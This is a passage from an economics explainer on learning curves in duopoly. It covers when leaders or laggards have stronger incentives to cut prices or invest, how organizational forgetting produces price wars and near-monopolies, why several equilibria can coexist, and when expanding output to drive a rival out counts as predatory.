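laggard's prize = B⁻ − B⁺

Subtracting the second from the first and regrouping gives

leader's prize − laggard's prize = (A⁺ + B⁺) − (A⁻ + B⁻)

The right-hand side is the firms' combined value if the leader wins minus their combined value if the laggard wins. So the laggard has the larger prize exactly when the firms' combined value is higher if the laggard wins.

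This holds even if neither firm cares about the other's profit. Any profit that passes from one firm to the other is in both prizes, so it cancels when we subtract one prize from the other, leaving only the pair's combined gain or loss. The proof needs no assumptions about demand or the shape of the learning curve, but it does need exactly two firms and a sale that one of them is sure to make. With a third seller, a firm that loses the sale could lose it to either rival.

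The last section's pricing rule, in which a discounted prize works like a cut in cost, now gives

laggard's price − leader's price = cost gap − β·(extra combined value if the laggard wins) − markup gap

If the laggard's next sale would bring it level, the middle term is the extra value of parity to the two firms. When that value is positive, the laggard cuts its price more for the sake of future gains than the leader does, though this alone doesn't guarantee that its price is lower.

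### One sale from parity

As an example, suppose costs follow the first two units of the 85 percent curve and then stop falling. The leader's cost is already 8.5, and the laggard's will fall from 10 to 8.5 with its first sale. In this example, σ = 1, β = 1/1.05 (an interest rate of 5 percent per sale), and neither firm can leave the market.

At parity each firm earns 1 per period on average, which is worth 21 in present value. Before that, let r be the leader's odds of winning a sale, its chance divided by the laggard's. If the leader loses the sale, the firms are level, and 21 next period is worth 20 today. If the laggard loses, nothing changes. The value formula from the last section then gives

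leader's value = r + 20

laggard's value = 21/r

The leader's prize is therefore r − 1, and the laggard's is 21 − 21/r. With logit demand, the log of r equals the difference between the two prices, so

ln r = 1.5 − [20·(1 − 1/r) − (r − 1)/1.05] − (r − 1/r)

The solution is r ≈ 1.073.

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | 8.50 | 10.00 |
| Value now | 21.07 | 19.57 |
| Value once level | 21.00 | 21.00 |
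| Prize | 0.07 | 1.43 |
| Price | 10.50 | 10.57 |
| Chance of the next sale | 52% | 48% |
| Price if both ignored the future | 11.13 | 11.61 |
| Chance if both ignored the future | 62% | 38% |

When the firms look ahead, the laggard cuts its price by 1.04 and the leader cuts its price by 0.62. Only 0.07 of the leader's cut comes from its discounted prize. The other 0.55 is a smaller markup, because a leader facing a cheaper rival can't charge as much above cost.

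The two firms are together worth 40.65 now and 42 at parity. The difference of 1.35, which is also the difference between the prizes, arises because the laggard still has to make one expensive unit. That unit costs an extra 1.5 at an uncertain date, or 1.43 in present value. Buyers pay slightly more while the laggard is behind than they will at parity, which recovers 0.07 of that cost. The firms bear almost all of the rest themselves, so they are jointly better off once the laggard has made the unit.

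The leader remains the favorite here, and still the gap closes, after about two buyers on average.

### How patience changes the answer

Solving the same case at other discount factors shows that parity isn't always worth more.

| β | Leader's prize | Laggard's prize | Extra combined value at parity | Leader's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.627 | 0.386 | −0.242 | 61.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.643 | 0.489 | −0.154 | 62.2% |
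| 0.5 | 0.590 | 0.742 | 0.152 | 61.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.306 | 1.172 | 0.866 | 56.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.155 | 1.341 | 1.186 | 53.6% |
| 1/1.05 | 0.073 | 1.426 | 1.353 | 51.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.015 | 1.485 | 1.470 | 50.4% |

Within a single period, the two firms earn more together when one is behind. If both ignore the future, they earn a combined 2.24, against 2 at parity. Very impatient firms care mainly about this difference, so the leader has the larger prize, and at β = 0.2 it does slightly better than when both firms ignore the future. Patient firms care more about the profit they have yet to give up on price cuts while the laggard learns.

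The dividing line in this case is simple. Parity is jointly worth more whenever

r < 1/(1 − β)

With a per-sale discount factor of β = 1/1.05, the leader's odds would have to exceed 21 to 1 before the advantage switched to the leader. That would take a cost gap of about 24 instead of 1.5. With a small gap, the advantage switches when β falls to about 0.39, which is extreme impatience over a single sale.

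A longer learning curve can reverse this even for fairly patient firms. In the earlier market with costs of 10.2, 10 and 2, a leader at the floor and β = 0.9, the firms' combined value depends on the laggard's position as follows:

| Laggard's distance from the floor | Two sales | One sale | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined value | 29.4 | 15.3 | 20.0 |

The laggard's first sale would cost the two firms a combined 14.1, mostly because it would immediately endanger the leader's very profitable position. The leader therefore has much more to gain from winning at that stage. After the laggard's first sale, the laggard has more to gain, and its next sale would add 4.7 to the combined total. The leader wins about 95 percent of sales at the first stage and 75 percent at the second, so about 19 of the 23 buyers that the laggard needs to catch up in that market come before its first sale.

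### When firms compete with effort

The same logic applies when firms compete by working harder instead of charging less. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) examines whether the current leader works harder than the laggard. In the model, two firms choose how much effort to make, and the state of competition between them changes partly at random and partly in response to their efforts.

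Suppose the lead s can change by small amounts. The leader's reward for widening it is the slope of its own value, dA/ds, and the laggard's reward for narrowing it is −dB/ds. The difference between them is

dA/ds − (−dB/ds) = d(A + B)/ds

If both firms have the same effort costs, the leader works harder where their combined value rises as the lead grows, and the laggard works harder where it falls. Budd and colleagues likewise find a joint-payoff effect, in which the state tends to move toward greater joint payoffs.

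The joint-payoff effect has two parts, because joint payoffs are the firms' combined market profits minus their combined effort costs. The joint-profit effect favors the leader when a lopsided market is more profitable, for example because it is close to a monopoly. Joint-cost effects can reinforce or oppose the joint-profit effect. Some follow from the pattern of profits, and others are endpoint effects, in which the firms move toward an extreme position because reaching it would let them reduce their effort.

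*A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen, 1989) isolates a joint-cost effect by holding the total benefit constant, which rules out any joint-profit effect. A player can be ahead, level or behind, and effort changes the odds of moving between these positions. In an example that fits these assumptions, a player gets 20 for ending the game ahead, 10 for ending level and 0 for ending behind. An effort of e costs e²/2 and moves the chance of a change by 0.1·e in that player's favor. With equal efforts, the laggard draws level a quarter of the time, and either of two level players pulls ahead a quarter of the time.

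In the last period, a leader and a laggard are competing for the same 10 points, so each makes an effort of 1. Level players each make an effort of 2, because effort can both put them ahead and stop them from falling behind. This effort reduces each level player's payoff by 2 points, compared with 0.5 for a leader or a laggard. Entering the period is therefore worth 17 points to a leader, 8 to a level player and 2 to a laggard.

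One period earlier, the leader stands to lose 9 if the laggard draws level, while the laggard stands to gain only 6, so their efforts are 0.9 and 0.6. These stakes differ by 3, which is the extra cost of effort that two level players would together bear in the last period. Rasmusen proves that the leader works harder in every period except the last, when both work equally hard.

Parity is costly in this game because firms compete hardest when they are level. In the one-step pricing example, by contrast, parity marked the end of learning. Other races show the same pattern as this game. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) describes a 1987 model by Harris and Vickers in which the leader makes the greater effort and both firms work harder as the gap between them shrinks. In Kassab and Xie's laboratory experiment on patent races, reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, average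 individual effort was highest when the players were tied.

But close rivals don't always fight hardest. Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, finds that a firm that is far enough ahead invests to make its lead durable, and a firm that is behind invests to win the lead back. If firms spend heavily when they are far apart, moving closer to parity can reduce their effort.

In simulations, Budd and colleagues found a further joint-cost effect that can be self-reinforcing. Suppose both firms expect to compete intensely when one is well ahead and less so when they are level. Their combined effort costs are then lower near parity, which gives the laggard more reason to work and the leader less, and their resulting efforts can confirm the expectation. In some equilibria of the model, the laggard works harder even though all the other effects favor the leader.

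So an economist who knew the profits and effort costs might still be unable to predict which firm would try harder. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* reports a similar difficulty in Harris and Vickers's model of a race, where their simulations suggested several equilibria for certain cost functions.

### When a better position makes investment pay more

A combined value summarizes everything that will happen later, so it is hard to observe. Athey and Schmutzler look instead for conditions on current profits and costs, and they allow for more than two firms. Let Y_i be firm i's accumulated improvement, a_i its investment in this period, π_i its profit in the market and k its cost of investing. For firms that consider only the current period, the leader invests at least as much as any firm behind it if three conditions hold:

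| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| A better position raises the return on investing at least as much as it raises the cost | ∂²π_i/∂a_i∂Y_i ≥ ∂²k/∂a_i∂Y_i |
| A better-placed rival lowers the return on investing | ∂²π_i/∂a_i∂Y_j ≤ 0 |
| A rival that invests more lowers the return on investing | ∂²π_i/∂a_i∂a_j ≤ 0 |

The firms must also be alike in everything but their positions. And once the other firms' choices are fixed, the game between any two firms in different positions must have only one equilibrium. If it has several, the result guarantees only that the leader invests more in at least one equilibrium.

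The first condition usually holds because a firm with a lower cost sells more units and so gains more from the next cut. When investment simply adds to a firm's position, the market profits need only satisfy

∂²π_i/∂Y_i² ≥ 0 and ∂²π_i/∂Y_i∂Y_j ≤ 0

The first inequality means that profit is convex in the firm's own position. Both inequalities hold under linear demand for differentiated products, whether firms choose prices or quantities. In the earlier two-period quantity model, later profit is ((10 + 2Y_i − Y_j)/3)², so the second derivative in Y_i is 8/9 and the cross derivative is −4/9. A small improvement in that model raises combined profit more if the leader makes it, by an amount proportional to its lead, so the joint-profit effect favors the leader.

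Wernerfelt (2022), in *Why are Firms Different?*, reaches a similar conclusion about productive assets that take a long time to build. When such assets complement one another, the firm that has more of them gains more from adding to them and is more likely than not to pull further ahead. This incentive persists because the firm can also use the assets in other markets, whereas the incentive to gain share in a single market typically fades.

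On a learning curve the first condition can fail. Let R(Y) be the total reduction in unit cost after Y units, and F the later profit as a function of the firm's own cost reduction. In Athey and Schmutzler's two-period version with quantity competition, the leader produces more if

R′(Y) + δ·[F″·R′(Y + a)² + F′·R″(Y + a)] ≥ 0

where δ is the discount factor and a is today's output. The first term is positive because a firm with a lower cost earns more from an extra unit today. The second is positive when later profit is convex. The third is negative on a flattening curve, because R″ is below zero and an extra unit teaches the leader less than it would teach the laggard. If the curve is nearly straight, or if δ is small, the leader still produces more. A sharp bend and patient firms can reverse that.

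Price competition complicates the analysis because a firm normally answers a rival's price cut with one of its own. Athey and Schmutzler replace the third condition with its opposite and still show that myopic leaders price more aggressively, provided each firm has a single best price. When firms look two periods ahead, the result again requires a learning curve that doesn't bend too much or a low discount factor.

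Over longer horizons, looking ahead reinforces the leader's advantage if firms commit to investment plans at the start. If they can respond to each other in every period, this still holds for two firms with quadratic payoffs and a finite horizon. With more than two firms, or with payoffs that aren't quadratic, patience can overturn it. Imitation also matters. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) finds that, in its benchmark without learning, the leader's research effort rises with its lead and the laggard's falls, but only if the laggard has no chance of copying the leader at once.

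A leader that invests more doesn't necessarily gain market share. If equal improvements by all firms increase total demand and give each firm the same number of extra sales, the leader's share falls, because it started with more than an equal share. The leader's share is more likely to rise when investment mainly takes customers from rivals, as advertising often does.

### Small steps and leaps

The laggard's gain also depends on the kind of improvement. An ordinary cost-saving project might cut any firm's unit cost by one dollar, while a patent on a new process might bring any firm to the same new unit cost. Athey and Schmutzler (1999), in *Innovation and the Emergence of Market Dominance*, observe that patent races usually have the second form, so the laggard gets a larger improvement than the leader for the same investment.

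In an example market, the price is 20 minus total output, the leader's cost is 8 and the laggard's is 10. The firms bid for one innovation, and each will bid up to its prize, which counts only the profit the innovation brings in the current period.

| Innovation and type of competition | Combined profit if the leader wins | Combined profit if the laggard wins | Leader's top bid | Laggard's top bid |
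|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts cost by 1; firms choose quantities | 33.9 | 29.9 | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| Cuts cost to 7; firms choose quantities | 33.9 | 35.2 | 15.0 | 16.3 |
| Cuts cost to 7; firms choose prices | 30.0 | 12.0 | 30.0 | 12.0 |

The leader outbids the laggard for the small step but loses the bidding for the leap when firms choose quantities. Both firms keep producing in that market, so cutting the laggard's cost from 10 to 7 raises combined profit more than cutting the leader's from 8 to 7.

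In the last row, the firms sell identical goods and compete on price. The firm with the lower cost makes every sale, at a price equal to its rival's cost. That price is 10 if the leader wins the patent but only 8 if the laggard wins, because the old leader is then the rival. The leader therefore bids much more. In Vickers's 1986 model of successive innovations, dominance likewise increases under price competition but not under quantity competition.

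When firms bid for patents on better products, the leader can keep or lose its position. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1987), in *Sequential Product Innovation and Industry Evolution*, derive a sufficient condition for the current leader to lose its position and a necessary and sufficient condition for its dominance to persist. Reinganum, in *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, finds that in a market with one incumbent and several challengers, each incumbent has a temporary monopoly until a more inventive challenger replaces it.

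A leader can also have weaker incentives because it has more to lose from a low price. Athey and Schmutzler reinterpret a 1992 model by Beggs and Klemperer in which customers find it costly to switch sellers. A price cut attracts new customers, but the firm must also give it to the loyal ones who would have paid more. The more loyal customers a firm has, the less it wants to cut its price, so

∂²π_i/∂a_i∂Y_i ≤ 0

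where a_i is the price cut and Y_i the stock of loyal customers. The laggard then charges less and the gap narrows, without any learning curve.

### Pulling ahead without a joint advantage

All the arguments so far depend on one firm having more to gain than the other. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, removes that difference by assuming that the two firms' payoffs always add up to the same total, so the leader's loss from falling back a step equals the laggard's gain. The leader still tends to pull further ahead, even though each firm has a fixed research budget and neither can outspend the other.

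The firms choose only which of two research paths to follow. If they take the same path, they both succeed or both fail, and the lead doesn't change. If they take different paths, their results are independent. In Cabral's example, two laboratories are looking for a better superconductor. Whether a ceramic works depends on the material, not on who tests it, so laboratories that test the same one get the same result.

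A leader that is far enough ahead already earns the maximum, so a longer lead adds less to its value than a shorter one would take away. In symbols,

A(s + 1) − A(s) < A(s) − A(s − 1)

The leader therefore wants to copy the laggard, which keeps the lead where it is, while the laggard wants to do something different. If the paths are equally promising, each firm picks between them at random with even odds. If path 1 is slightly better, the leader takes it more often than the laggard does. The laggard gives up some chance of success in order to avoid matching the leader. On average, the lead changes each period by

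(q₁ − q₂)·(x_leader − x_laggard)

where q₁ and q₂ are the two paths' chances of success and each x is a firm's probability of taking path 1.

For example, suppose the paths succeed 50 and 45 percent of the time, and losing a step would hurt the leader twice as much as gaining one would help. The leader then takes the better path 65 percent of the time and the laggard takes it 35 percent of the time. The lead grows by 0.015 steps per period on average, or one step in about 67 periods. This growth is slow enough that a few lucky results for the laggard could easily outweigh it.

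The result holds only under certain conditions. If one path is much better, both firms take it and the lead stops changing. Cabral proves the main version only for leads large enough to give the leader its maximum payoff, although other versions cover every lead under further assumptions about patience. It also matters that there are only two players. Cabral compares the game to sailing, where the leader in a two-boat race can copy its opponent's moves, but the leader of a fleet faces a harder problem.

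### What favors each firm

Several of these conditions can hold in the same market. The joint comparison in the last row adds up all the effects that work through the two firms' prizes.

| Favors the leader | Favors the laggard |
|---|---|
| Profit is convex in a firm's own position: ∂²π_i/∂Y_i² > 0 | The learning curve flattens: R″ < 0, with patient firms |
| Investment complements an existing advantage: ∂²π_i/∂a_i∂Y_i > ∂²k/∂a_i∂Y_i | The leader is at its floor and the laggard is one sale away: r < 1/(1 − β) |
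| Level firms spend the most on fighting each other | One innovation takes either firm to the same cost, and firms choose quantities |
| The laggard takes a worse research path to be different: x_leader > x_laggard, with q₁ > q₂ | Loyal customers make price cuts expensive: ∂²π_i/∂a_i∂Y_i < 0 |
| Combined value is higher if the leader wins: A⁺ + B⁺ > A⁻ + B⁻ | Combined value is higher if the laggard wins: A⁻ + B⁻ > A⁺ + B⁺ |

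## What changes when know-how can be lost?

In all the models so far, a firm keeps whatever it learns. Real firms lose know-how when experienced staff leave, when a production line stands idle, or when the work changes too much for old experience to help (as might happen to an AI lab whose methods go out of date). Economists call this organizational forgetting. It is one possible reason Boeing's labor per bomber rose again at the end of 1944.

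Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, add forgetting to Cabral and Riordan's model and find that it does much more than slow firms' progress down their learning curves. Two initially identical firms may share the market evenly, or one of them may hold nearly all of it for tens of thousands of sales.

### A firm with more know-how forgets more often

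The firms compete for each buyer as before, but a firm with know-how e now also loses one unit each period with probability

1 − (1 − δ)^e

Here δ is the forgetting rate, whereas in the two-period model it was a discount factor. If each unit of know-how had its own chance δ of disappearing, this formula would give the chance that at least one did. But the firm never loses more than one unit per period, and its know-how can't fall below 1.

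In the baseline, know-how runs from 1 to 30. Unit cost follows the 85 percent curve from 10 down to a floor of 5.30 when know-how reaches 15. The discount factor is 1/1.05, and neither firm can leave the market. Know-how beyond 15 doesn't lower cost further, but it serves as a reserve, since a firm at 25 can lose ten units before its cost starts to rise.

| Know-how (e) | 1 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
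| Chance of losing a unit, δ = 0.0275 | 3% | 13% | 34% | 50% | 57% |
| Chance of losing a unit, δ = 0.08 | 8% | 34% | 71% | 88% | 92% |

A firm's know-how holds steady, on average, when its chance of making a sale equals its chance of losing a unit of know-how. At δ = 0.0275, two firms that split sales evenly settle at about 25 units each, well past the 15 units at which cost reaches its floor. At δ = 0.08, they settle at about 8 units each, with a unit cost of 6.1. A firm then needs 71 percent of sales to stay at 15 units, so only one firm can stay at the cost floor.

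### Forgetting works like impatience

Adding forgetting to the earlier market example shows how it changes prices. In that market, a firm's cost falls from 10 to 8.5 with its first sale, and the interest rate is 5 percent per sale. Without forgetting, the laggard soon caught up and the firms stayed level forever. Now suppose that a firm that has learned forgets with probability φ whenever it misses a sale, and its cost returns to 10. A firm that makes the sale keeps its know-how.

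Solving for the firms' values as before, the leader's odds r of making the next sale satisfy

1.5 = ln r + d·(r − 1) + (1 − 1/r)/d, where d = 1 − β(1 − φ)

The leader's odds depend on the discount factor β and the chance of forgetting φ only through the product β(1 − φ), so raising φ changes them in the same way as lowering β. The laggard has less reason to pay for parity because it won't last.

| Chance of forgetting after a missed sale (φ) | Leader's chance of the next sale | Periods in which one firm leads | Average wait for a change of leader |
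|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | none in the long run | – |
| 0.1 | 55% | 20% | 20 sales |
| 0.25 | 59% | 45% | 9 sales |
| 0.5 | 62% | 72% | 5 sales |
| 1 | 62% | 100% | 3 sales |

Forgetting increases the leader's advantage and keeps creating new leads after old ones have disappeared. But when firms forget very quickly, the leader loses its position quickly too. At φ = 1, there is always a leader charging the lower price, but each firm leads only half the time.

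This market has only two levels of know-how, so a leader can never build up a reserve of it. If there were thirty levels, a leader could build one, and its lead might last far longer.

### Four patterns of pricing

Besanko and colleagues describe four typical equilibria and name each after the shape of the surface that plots a firm's price against both firms' know-how.

In a *flat equilibrium without well*, prices are fairly even whatever the firms' positions. This equilibrium occurs at the baseline progress ratio when firms never forget. The leader charges a little less than the laggard, and both eventually reach the cost floor and split the market equally.

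A *flat equilibrium with well* has one price war, at the beginning, when neither firm has learned much and both cut prices deeply to get ahead. Once one pulls ahead, prices rise and become fairly even. The winner leads for a while, but the laggard can catch up, so the early war doesn't determine who has the larger share in the long run.

In a *trenchy equilibrium*, the firms cut prices whenever they have the same know-how, even if both already have more than they need to reach the lowest cost. The "trench" is the line of low prices along the diagonal of the plot, where the firms' know-how is equal. When one firm gets ahead, both raise their prices, and the market tends to stay moderately uneven. The lead changes hands after 295 periods on average.

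An *extra-trenchy equilibrium* also has price wars between very unequal firms. Whenever the laggard starts to move down its learning curve, the leader cuts its price to stop it, and the laggard then forgets what little it has learned. At δ = 0.08, in the most likely long-run state, one firm has know-how of 26 and the other has 1. A change of leader takes 83,406 periods on average. If the firms compete for one order a week, that is about 1,600 years, compared with less than six years in the trenchy equilibrium.

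The forgetting formula helps explain why the lopsided state is so stable. At δ = 0.08, a firm with 26 units of know-how loses one in 89 percent of periods, so it stays at that level if it makes about 89 percent of the sales. Its rival makes the other 11 percent. Once the rival has a second unit, it has a 15 percent chance per period of losing one, and it usually slips back to a single unit.

The leader's lower cost can't account for all of those sales. The cost gap at (26, 1) is 4.70, which would give the leader about 79 percent of sales if both firms ignored the future. The other ten percentage points have to come from the prizes. Either the leader prices low to keep its rival at the top of the learning curve, or the rival has little incentive to try to move down it, or both.

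### How a price war between equals sustains itself

Fights between level firms that have nothing more to learn are harder to explain. In three states of the trenchy equilibrium, (21, 20), (21, 21) and (28, 21), every firm has a unit cost of 5.30. The leader at (28, 21) therefore has no cost advantage over the laggard, but it can forget thirteen units before its cost rises, while the laggard can forget only six.

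Suppose the firms are at (21, 20) and the laggard makes the next sale. If neither firm forgets, they are level at (21, 21) and a price war begins. Both lose money in the war, and the laggard may well lose it. So at (21, 20) the laggard doesn't try very hard to catch up, which lets the leader pull away towards a state like (28, 21), where prices are comfortably high. With a forgetting rate of 0.0275, the leader then needs only about 55 percent of sales to keep its know-how near 28.

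At (21, 21), the firms fight for that comfortable lead. It is worth fighting for because it lasts, and it lasts because the laggard wants to avoid another fight. If both firms expected a lead to disappear quickly, neither would pay much to get one, so the laggard would have no fight to avoid and no reason to hold back.

A simplified market puts numbers on this. Let the firm that makes a sale always gain a unit of know-how and the other firm always lose one. The firms start at (17, 17) and can move apart as far as (20, 14), where further sales by the leader change nothing. Costs follow the baseline curve, so they are equal everywhere except at (20, 14), where the laggard's cost is 0.09 higher. (Without even that difference, the lead would have no bearing on profits, and strategies that depend only on payoff-relevant facts would have to ignore it.) Demand is logit with σ = 1 and the discount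 factor is 0.99. Here is one equilibrium:

| Know-how | (17, 17) | (18, 16) | (19, 15) | (20, 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's price | 0.98 | 4.76 | 6.41 | 7.08 |
| Laggard's price | 0.98 | 6.67 | 7.53 | 7.44 |
| Leader's chance of the next sale | 50% | 87% | 75% | 59% |
| Leader's value | 68.8 | 74.9 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Laggard's value | 68.8 | 68.5 | 69.0 | 69.4 |

Two equal firms, each with a unit cost of 5.30, both charge 0.98. The firm that makes the sale moves to a position worth 74.9, while the other moves to one worth 68.5.

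At (18, 16), the laggard is slightly better off losing the sale. It is worth 69.0 if it loses and falls further behind, compared with 68.8 if it wins and returns to the price war. Its prize is therefore negative, and it charges more than it would if it ignored the future. The leader's prize is 8.4, because losing the sale would take it from a secure lead back into the price war, so it charges less than its own cost to prevent that.

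The cost gap of 0.09 is far too small to explain any of this. With the same costs, buyers and discount factor, the market has another equilibrium in which the firms charge 7.40 when they are level. There, the leader has a 48 to 50 percent chance of making the next sale, whatever its lead. Starting from (18, 16), the rival takes the lead after about 13 sales on average, compared with 173 in the equilibrium with the price war. Each firm is also worth 101 at the start instead of 69.

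In a third equilibrium, neither firm wants to lead. Both charge 11.59 when they are level, and a leader is less likely than its rival to make the next sale. This equilibrium is probably an artifact, since it depends on buyers having to buy from one of the two firms at any price.

At an interest rate of 5 percent per sale, this small market has only one equilibrium, and the leader has a modest advantage. Besanko and colleagues find self-sustaining price wars at that interest rate, but their firms have thirty levels of know-how, so one can get much further ahead of the other.

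### Why there are several equilibria

Cabral and Riordan's model without exit has a single equilibrium because know-how can only go up. Once the industry leaves a state it never returns, so we can find the prices in the final state first and then work backwards, one state at a time. At each step we already know the prices in all later states, and only one pair of current prices is consistent with them. Abbring, Campbell and Yang (2026), in *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly*, call games of this sort directional.

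When firms can forget, the industry has no final state. It can move from (21, 20) to (21, 21) and back, so the best price in each state depends on the price firms expect in the other. More than one set of prices may make all these expectations correct.

A game can have a single equilibrium without being directional if other features restrict it enough. Abbring and colleagues prove that their model has essentially one equilibrium, in a market where demand can rise and fall but a firm's technology never gets worse. Firms in the model decide only whether to enter and whether to stay, and the proof considers only equilibria in which a better firm never leaves while a worse one remains. Abbring and colleagues add that economists know little about the set of equilibria in more general models, where firms choose how much to invest, beyond computed examples such as the forgetting model.

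Besanko and colleagues compute their equilibria with a path-following method. They start from a case with a known solution, such as a forgetting rate of δ = 0, change δ by a tiny amount, and adjust all the prices until they form an equilibrium again. Repeating this traces a path of equilibria. Sometimes the path bends back, so δ falls for a while before rising again. Every forgetting rate in that stretch then has at least three equilibria, one for each time the path passes over it. Other equilibria form closed loops separate from the main path.

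They find up to nine equilibria for the same parameters. For example, the flat equilibrium with a well and the trenchy equilibrium both exist at a progress ratio of 0.85 and a forgetting rate of 0.0275. There may be more, because path-following can miss equilibria, as Sweeting, Jia and colleagues (2022) note in *Dynamic Price Competition, Learning-by-Doing, and Strategic Buyers*.

An older and simpler method starts with a guess at the prices, works out each firm's best response, and repeats until the prices stop changing. Besanko and colleagues show that this method can't settle on an equilibrium where the path runs backwards. A researcher who used it would miss a good share of the equilibria and might conclude that there is only one. If real firms adjust their prices in a similar way, some of the nine equilibria may also be poor predictions of behavior. But this objection usually doesn't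 apply to at least two of them, since a backward stretch connects two forward ones.

Blevins and Jeong (2026) point out in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* that multiple equilibria are concentrated where the know-how gained from learning roughly balances the know-how lost to forgetting. The equilibrium is provably unique at both extremes, when firms never forget and when they forget every period. In between, where gains and losses roughly balance, the industry doesn't drift up or down by itself, so small differences in pricing determine its direction.

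Dynamic competition isn't always indeterminate. Blevins and Jeong searched more than 100 million combinations of parameters in a different model, in which firms enter and leave a market, and usually found a single equilibrium. When there were several, there were typically two stable equilibria, each favoring a different firm, and an unstable one that treated the firms alike.

In a market with several possible equilibria, whether one firm will dominate depends on what the firms expect of each other, as well as on costs, buyers' tastes, the interest rate and the forgetting rate. If both firms believe that a lead will last, they compete hard for it, and this makes the lead last.

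### Why moderate forgetting produces the most lopsided markets

The long-run market stays balanced when forgetting is either very weak or very strong. We can see why by working out how much know-how each firm could maintain if one firm kept 90 percent of the sales, ignoring random ups and downs.

| Forgetting rate (δ) | Know-how of each firm at an even split | Leader's and laggard's know-how at 90–10 | Cost gap at 90–10 |
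|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 30 and 10.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.0275 | 24.9 | 30 and 3.8 | 2.02 |
| 0.08 | 8.3 | 27.6 and 1.3 | 4.17 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 10.3 and 1 | 4.21 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.3 and 1 | 2.45 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

When forgetting is very weak, a laggard that makes one sale in ten can still retain most of what it learns. Its cost stays within half a dollar of the leader's, a gap far too small to keep it at one sale in ten. It wins more sales, accumulates more know-how and reaches the cost floor, and the leader can't push it back.

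At the other extreme, the leader can't keep its know-how. A firm that forgets in nine periods out of ten, even with a single unit of experience, stays near the start of the learning curve, where costs are highest, however much it sells. Both firms therefore have a unit cost close to 10, and neither has an advantage.

The cost gap between the firms is largest when know-how is lost at a moderate rate, because one firm can stay near the minimum cost by making most of the sales, but two can't both do so. The first firm to get well ahead has a big cost advantage, and each sale it wins also deprives its rival of experience it needs to maintain its know-how. So once one firm has much more know-how than the other, the imbalance may last.

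The table shows that, with moderate forgetting, a learning curve that would otherwise have led to an equal duopoly can support a near-monopoly. It doesn't prove that a lopsided market will arise at δ = 0.08, because a cost gap of 4.17 alone would give the leader only about 77 percent of sales. Whether the leader gets more than that again depends on how hard the firms compete for future advantage.

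### Underpricing and dominance are different things

Increasing dominance is a property of prices. Besanko and colleagues show that a market with this property may not become dominated by one firm, and that one firm can come to dominate a market without it.

In their model without forgetting, the leader always charges the lower price. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, using each firm's chance of making the sale as its market share, and find the period when the index's expected value is highest. At a progress ratio of 0.85, that peak is only 0.52, roughly a 60–40 split. At any other progress ratio it is at most 0.67, roughly a 79–21 split. Even these peaks are temporary, so increasing dominance isn't enough to produce a market dominated by one firm.

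When know-how can be lost, a near-monopoly can arise even though the property fails, so the property isn't necessary for a near-monopoly either. A leader with 89 percent of sales corresponds to a concentration index of 0.80. The property fails if the laggard charges less at even one pair of know-how levels, including pairs the industry hardly ever reaches. Long-run concentration depends on prices at the pairs where the industry usually is, and on whether those prices keep it there.

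Strong increasing dominance is also a poor guide to how long a lead lasts. In the simplified market with the price war, the property fails because the leader's chance of making the next sale falls from 87 to 75 to 59 percent as its lead grows. Yet a lead lasts more than ten times as long as when the same firms price evenly, because the leader defends its position hardest when the laggard is about to draw level and can relax when it is far ahead.

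This makes dominance hard to detect from prices. At (20, 14), the leader charges 7.08 and the laggard 7.44, and sales split 59–41, so an observer might expect the lead to disappear soon. The price war that protects the lead would break out only if the laggard came close to parity, which seldom happens because both firms expect the war.

The near-monopoly at (26, 1) also depends on the laggard staying in a market where it makes about one sale in nine. The laggard cannot leave in the model, but a real firm in that position would probably consider leaving.

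## What happens when the laggard can be driven out?

In the near-monopoly at (26, 1), the laggard makes about 11 percent of the sales. By the value formula given earlier, that brings in about 0.12 per period, compared with 1 for a firm with half the market. The laggard should close if it must pay more than 0.12 per period to stay open and would save that money by closing. Economists call an expense like this an avoidable fixed cost. It includes next year's rent, but not money already spent on a specialized plant.

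In the models without exit or forgetting, the laggard always reached the cost floor eventually. If the laggard can exit, the leader only has to stay ahead until the laggard gives up. Because learning also deters new entrants, a temporary cost advantage can then become a lasting monopoly.

### An extra reason to expand

In their 1997 paper, Cabral and Riordan add exit to the two-period quantity model. Firm A is committed to the market. Firm B must pay a fixed cost to operate in the second period, learns the amount at the end of the first, and leaves if its second-period profit wouldn't cover it. By producing more in the first period, A reduces B's later profit and so makes B likelier to leave. One more unit therefore brings A an extra reward:

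discount factor × rise in the chance of exit × (monopoly profit − duopoly profit)

With the earlier numbers (a = 20, b = 10, γ = 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9) and a fixed cost for B that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 15, each extra unit A makes raises the chance of B's exit by about 7 percentage points in equilibrium. A would earn 32.6 as a monopolist and 15.7 as a duopolist, so that higher chance of exit is worth 1.05 per unit to A after discounting. A therefore makes 4.71 units instead of 3.88.

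The joint-payoff effect also favors A. Before B's fixed cost, the two firms would earn 27.8 together in a duopoly, less than A would earn alone, so A gains more from B's exit than B loses.

The two firms start with the same unit cost, so neither leads at first. Cabral and Riordan suggest that A might own specialized equipment that it has already paid for, while B uses general-purpose equipment. B is then easier to drive out because it could use its equipment elsewhere.

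### What makes an act predatory

Cabral and Riordan call an act predatory if a different act would have made the rival more likely to survive, and would have been more profitable if the choice did not affect the rival's chance of survival. A's output of 4.71 units meets this definition. A would earn more by producing less if its output did not affect B's chance of exit.

An older definition, by Ordover and Willig, is based on what would be profitable if the rival were certain to survive. Cabral and Riordan object that B might leave anyway because its fixed cost turned out to be high. A firm that takes this possibility into account isn't necessarily trying to drive B out.

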